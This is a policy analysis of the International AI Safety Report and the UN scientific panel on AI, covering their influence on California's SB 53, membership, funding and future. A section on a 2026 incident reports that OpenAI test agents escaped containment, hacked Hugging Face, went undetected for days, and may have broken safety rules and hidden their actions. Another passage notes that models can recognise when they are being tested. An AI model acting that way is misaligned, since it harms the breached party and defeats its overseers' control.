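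There is even less evidence that the Report has influenced companies. Many companies review drafts, so their staff know the findings, but there is no public evidence that any of them rewrote its safety framework or delayed a model because of the Report. Three developers took precautions against biological weapons in 2025 because of their own tests and policies, and the first Key Update described those precautions afterwards.

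Safety frameworks were also already common among the leading developers when California made them compulsory, as the legislators acknowledge in SB 53. Wiener's office described the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law. The companies' influence on the law is clearer here than the Report's influence on the companies. If the Report does affect how companies behave, it will probably be through laws like this one.

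### Can a report without recommendations matter?

A sceptic could conclude that officials cite the Report when it supports what they already wanted to do. Wiener, for example, was trying to regulate frontier models before the first full edition existed. Both sides of a debate can also use the evidence dilemma, the idea that officials quote most fully. Supporters of a bill can quote the warning that waiting may leave society unprepared, and opponents can quote the warning that early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary". And since the Report makes no recommendations, nobody can ask a minister why the government ignored them. When the 2026 report came out, Bengio told Transformer, "The ball is in policymakers' hands", but they are free not to act.

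Some readers find recommendations in the report, although it is officially barred from making any. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) wrote that the 2026 report "recommends" combining several methods of managing risk and "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, correctly states that the report does not propose specific policies. IISD's reading is natural, because if scientists find that several safeguards together work better than one, most officials will take that as advice. The findings are therefore more practical than the ban suggests, but they don't specify which law a government should pass or how much it should spend.

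The Report's defenders can reply that a scientific review is supposed to give people a common starting point and leave the decisions to others. In California, for example, Bengio's team assessed the evidence, Bommasani and colleagues derived policy principles from it without arguing for or against any bill, and the legislators decided what to require. If the 2025 report had endorsed something like SB 1047, a group appointed by the governor who had just vetoed that bill would have found the report much harder to use. Governments with very different policies, such as those of China and India, might also have been less willing to nominate someone.

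The rule also doesn't stop Bengio from giving advice elsewhere. When the EU published its code, he and the other chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter issued a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, set up a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and keep the strictest obligations focused on the most advanced models. The Report leaves out proposals of this kind. Bengio could make them without involving the governments on his panel, although a government that distrusts his politics may not distinguish between his roles.

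The defenders' argument is hard to test, because almost any discussion of AI risk could count as evidence that the Report has shaped the debate. Talk of biological attacks and loss of control is weak evidence, since California policymakers were already familiar with both. The use of the "evidence dilemma" is stronger evidence, because the idea is distinctive, California officials quoted it with its source, and the state's experts used it to explain why they wanted more transparency. The Report changed how these experts argued for acting under uncertainty, though they might have recommended the same things without it.

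California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review new evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The department is supposed to consider the scientific literature and international standards. If it recommends a change and cites one of the Report's findings as the reason, and the legislature adopts the change, that would be much stronger evidence that the Report influenced a decision than anything in the documents so far.

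## Can the report continue alongside the UN's scientific panel on AI?

The Report can continue alongside the UN's scientific panel on AI. The two differ in scope, and the UN's experts already use the Report as a source. But the Report still has no permanent host, and neither Bengio's team nor the UK government appears to have announced a third edition.

### The UN Panel and its members

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a yearly report, and can publish "thematic briefs" in between. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel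 on AI, 2026), much like the Report's. The resolution restricts the UN Panel to non-military matters, so its members leave out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

The Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said they would let all countries "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to Euronews (2026). The members then elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as the first co-chairs.

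The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 40 members from 37 countries, including two each from the United States, China and Germany. Seventeen of these countries, including Russia, Iran and South Africa, had no nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 report. Eight of the UN panel's members are from African countries, while only three African countries nominated an adviser to the Report. The UN panel is a little less geographically dispersed than its members' nationalities suggest, because eight members hold posts at American universities, including Iran's Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon and Senegal's Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton.

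The two members listed under the United States are also academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Their membership doesn't mean the US government supports the UN Panel. In the month of the vote, Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The UN Panel has no governing power, but it reports to a UN forum on AI governance, so the administration probably has more reason to distrust it than to distrust the Report.

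### The preliminary report of July 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's members had first met only in March, and Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. A comprehensive report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

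The members covered seven areas, from AI science to child safety, and gave the benefits of AI much more space than the Report does. In India, for example, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes and saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. This worked because a care network already existed to treat them. The members also described the harm AI can do when it handles a language badly. One translation into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, mistakenly told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics.

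Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 report partly because the UN Panel would cover AI's broader effects. The panel's preliminary report covers bias, privacy, the environment, market concentration and the divide between rich and poor countries, though some only briefly. Its main findings on the environment fill a single bullet point. Copyright, which also lost its chapter in the 2026 report, gets only passing mentions.

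The UN Panel also updated the evidence on advanced AI. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and the best on Humanity's Last Exam had reached 45%. The Report's figures for the two tests, from autumn 2025, were about 25% and 26%. Bengio's team had published nothing new on capabilities since February, so for a few months the UN Panel did the job of the Key Updates.

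Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and said that 40 people from different contexts tend to move towards the centre. This makes the text harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but a member's well-founded minority view may be left out during negotiation. The Report can more easily set out rival views at length, because only the Chair has to settle its text.

At the launch, a journalist asked why the members had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make their work "very politicized". The members did not avoid recommendations entirely, however. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

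There are also signs of haste. The executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the economy chapter uses 1940 for what is evidently the same finding. The reference list includes the 2026 report twice, under different numbers.

### How much do the two bodies share?

The UN Panel's preliminary report never names the Report in its main text, but it cites the Report in at least eight places. Seven of the citations are to the 2026 report and one is to the first Key Update. The preliminary report cites the Report as evidence, for example, that developers control most of the information about the safety of their models and that nobody can withdraw an open model after release. It also cites the Report for the evidence dilemma. That idea appears again in the executive summary, which has no references, so readers could easily take it for the UN Panel's own.

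The UN panel's members describe other expert assessments of AI as valuable, but limited by geography, by the perspective of a particular sector or by "lack of continuity". The last limit certainly applies to the Report. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its work "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The first full edition of the Report came out 17 months earlier, so whether the panel's assessment was the first depends on what counts as global and on the inclusion of opportunities.

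The two projects also share some people. Bengio leads both, and Balaraman Ravindran is a member of the UN Panel and India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. Another UN Panel member, Qinghua Lu, works at the same Australian science agency as Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu, and the preliminary report cites papers they wrote together.

The two groups often agree. Both warn that models can recognise when they are being tested, that companies know much more than governments, and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because the second group read the first group's work and the same person leads both.

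### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not notice the attack for days, and the FBI became involved. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, dates it from May to July, which may include earlier stages of the incident.

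Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an AI agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The company said the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, Scientific American reported. It had found no sign of changes to its public models, but was still checking whether the breach affected partner or customer data.

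The UN Panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives two explanations for the breach. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. If so, better isolation of the test and closer monitoring would help a lot. The more worrying explanation is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody chose, leading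 them to break safety rules they understand and hide what they do. In that case, an agent that understands a safeguard might plan around it, and repairing the faults that allowed the breach would not be enough.

Both explanations can be true. The security failures are easier to establish from a single incident, because investigators can examine what the agents could reach and who was watching them. It is harder to establish how an agent acquired a goal, and the UN Panel relied partly on wider research for this. An agent can be misaligned without having any lasting aim beyond its current task.

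The UN Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That position is careful, but the press release is less careful when it describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one contained breach, even with other research behind it.

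The incident does not directly contradict the 2026 report's judgment that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The apparent difference is partly one of definition. The 2025 report's definition of loss of control requires that there be no clear way to regain it, while the UN Panel's brief uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July breach falls well short of the 2025 report's definition because Hugging Face contained the agent, but it comes much closer to the UN Panel's because the agent's developer missed the attack for days.

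The brief appeared less than ten weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. It was an unedited advance version, but it gave governments an assessment from international experts while the incident was still recent.

### The two bodies compared

| | The Report | The UN Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | The UK chose the Chair, who appoints the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members, who elect the co-chairs |
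| Who pays | Mainly the UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with support from UN staff |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Speed | Two full editions and two Key Updates since January 2025 | A yearly report, plus briefs when needed |
| Final say on the text | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus |
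| Government review | Nominees comment on drafts but have no veto | No UN review or approval of findings |
| United States | No nominee for the 2026 report, but many American writers and advisers | Two members |
| China | One nominee | Two members |
| Company staff | No writer of the 2026 report lists a major AI developer as an employer; companies review drafts | Members include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |

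Governments have less influence over the UN Panel's text than their power to appoint its members might suggest. The account of how the members wrote the preliminary report includes no round of government comments, whereas the Report's advisers do see drafts. The UN also did not adopt the Oxford Martin proposal to let a council of governments amend the wording.

The UN Panel's independence from companies is more open to question. Its members serve in a personal capacity, but a researcher at Google DeepMind or Meta still has an employer with a direct interest in the findings. The Report's team keeps more distance from companies, which comment on drafts but don't write them.

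Funding is another concern. Four days after the brief on OpenAI came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The brief was critical of OpenAI, which is some evidence that the donations did not make the panel lenient. But the UN Panel's secretariat acknowledges that the members could not have done their work without the donors, so a donor could do real harm by withdrawing. The Report depends even more heavily on a single funder, the UK government, although that government doesn't develop frontier models.

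### What happened to the two-track plan?

In 2024, before the UN Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues recommended a broad assessment at the UN and a separate, narrower one led by scientists. They thought no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically inclusive all at once. Covering more subjects, for instance, would attract more countries but also give them more to disagree about, and a disagreement could stop the work.

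The UN Panel differs from what Pouget and colleagues had wanted, which was a UN process running over several years, with governments taking part in the drafting because the negotiation itself would build commitment. They warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which is close to what the Panel is, because they thought it might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win the political support that the UN can offer.

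So far the warning looks half right. The UN Panel has been much faster than they expected of a UN process, and its September brief was as focused on advanced AI as anything Bengio's other team has published. But its preliminary report has only a few short passages on loss of control, among many other subjects, while the 2026 report has a chapter on it. It is too early to judge the political support. Governments voted for the members, but none has had to approve a finding, and any government can ignore the UN Panel as easily as it can ignore the Report.

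The second track exists, but without the "permanent institutional home" that Pouget and colleagues thought it needed. They considered three possible hosts:

- The network of AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge close at hand, but was young and included few countries. It has since taken "safety" out of its name, and China is still not a member.
- The OECD had the best record of producing yearly technical reports. It already nominates an adviser to the Report and supplied the scenarios for 2030. But most of its members are wealthy countries, China is not one of them, and it generally works by consensus, which could give the United States a way to obstruct a report that it no longer backs.
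- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations, was the most independent and inclusive of the three. Its weakness was money, since it often raises funds project by project.

Pouget and colleagues also wanted a formal link between the tracks, such as an agreement that the UN would request the narrower report as an input to its own. No such agreement appears to exist. The tracks are connected mostly by Bengio's involvement in both, and by the citations. Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts, but they also warned that too close a connection would let one project's problems spread to the other. For example, a dispute over Bengio's views or interests would now affect both.

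### Should the Report merge into the UN Panel?

The best argument for a merger is that the UN Panel already has much of what the Report lacks. The Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, members with fixed terms, a regular place in a meeting of governments, and a broader range of countries. It has also shown that it can publish quickly on advanced AI. Two reports on overlapping evidence take up the time of the same few specialists, and a minister who receives both may wonder which to read. Despite their doubts, Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

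A merger could also end the Report's dependence on British money and staff. Governments outside the Bletchley group would find it harder to treat the findings as the work of the UK and its allies.

However, if the Report ended, the UN Panel would have to do a large amount of detailed work itself or find another source. Its members cited the Report because somebody else had already sorted through the technical literature. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report. The UN Panel has 40 members, who cover topics ranging from crop forecasts to children's toys, and its secretariat lists three people for editing and drafting support.

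The UN's finances are another reason for caution. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their contributions in full and on time, and described a newly agreed reform to ease the resulting cash shortage. The military exclusion could also cause trouble, because civilian and military uses are hard to separate for cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the Report's main subjects. A government could use the resolution to object to a chapter it disliked.

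Keeping the projects separate also means that one can continue if the other fails. The Report continued after it lost its American nominee, and would probably survive a political crisis at the UN. The UN Panel could continue if a British government lost interest in the Report. This safeguard would be stronger if different people led the two projects.

On balance, the case for keeping both is stronger, at least until the UN Panel has produced a full report, provided the two groups divide the work. If the Report's next edition covered the same topics as the UN Panel's report with slightly newer figures, there would be little reason to pay for it. The Report is valuable for its long, technical chapters on a few risks, which include the disagreements. A formal agreement like the one Pouget and colleagues proposed could preserve that value at little cost, by making the Report a regular source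 for the UN Panel without putting it under the UN's control.

### A home, a chair and a third edition

The UK promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for the Report. They do not appear to have agreed on one, so the promise still applies, and the UK would break it by closing the secretariat without finding a new host. But the UK did not promise a particular number of editions, so the secretariat could stay open while publishing little.

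Bengio's original extension as Chair covered only 2025, but he stayed on for the February 2026 edition. Neither he nor the UK government appears to have said how long he will continue. His three-year term on the UN Panel also began that month, and if he keeps both posts he will be responsible for two international reviews of AI. A new Chair for the Report would reduce the overlap and give readers a more independent second opinion, but the Report would lose its best-known advocate.

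No third edition has been announced, but that is weak evidence that the series has ended. Both full editions came out shortly before a summit, and the next summit is not until June 2027. If the team again stops adding evidence about two months before publication, it could still be collecting studies that spring. Planning for the 2026 report began about a year before it appeared, and little of that work was visible to outsiders.

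There is still some reason for concern about the report's future. By December 2025, the team had published two Key Updates ahead of its next report, but by December 2026 it had published none since that report came out in February. The known contract with Mila, which paid for specialists on the 2026 report, expired in March. A new contract would be one of the earliest public signs of another edition, as the last one was in June 2025, eight months before the 2026 report.
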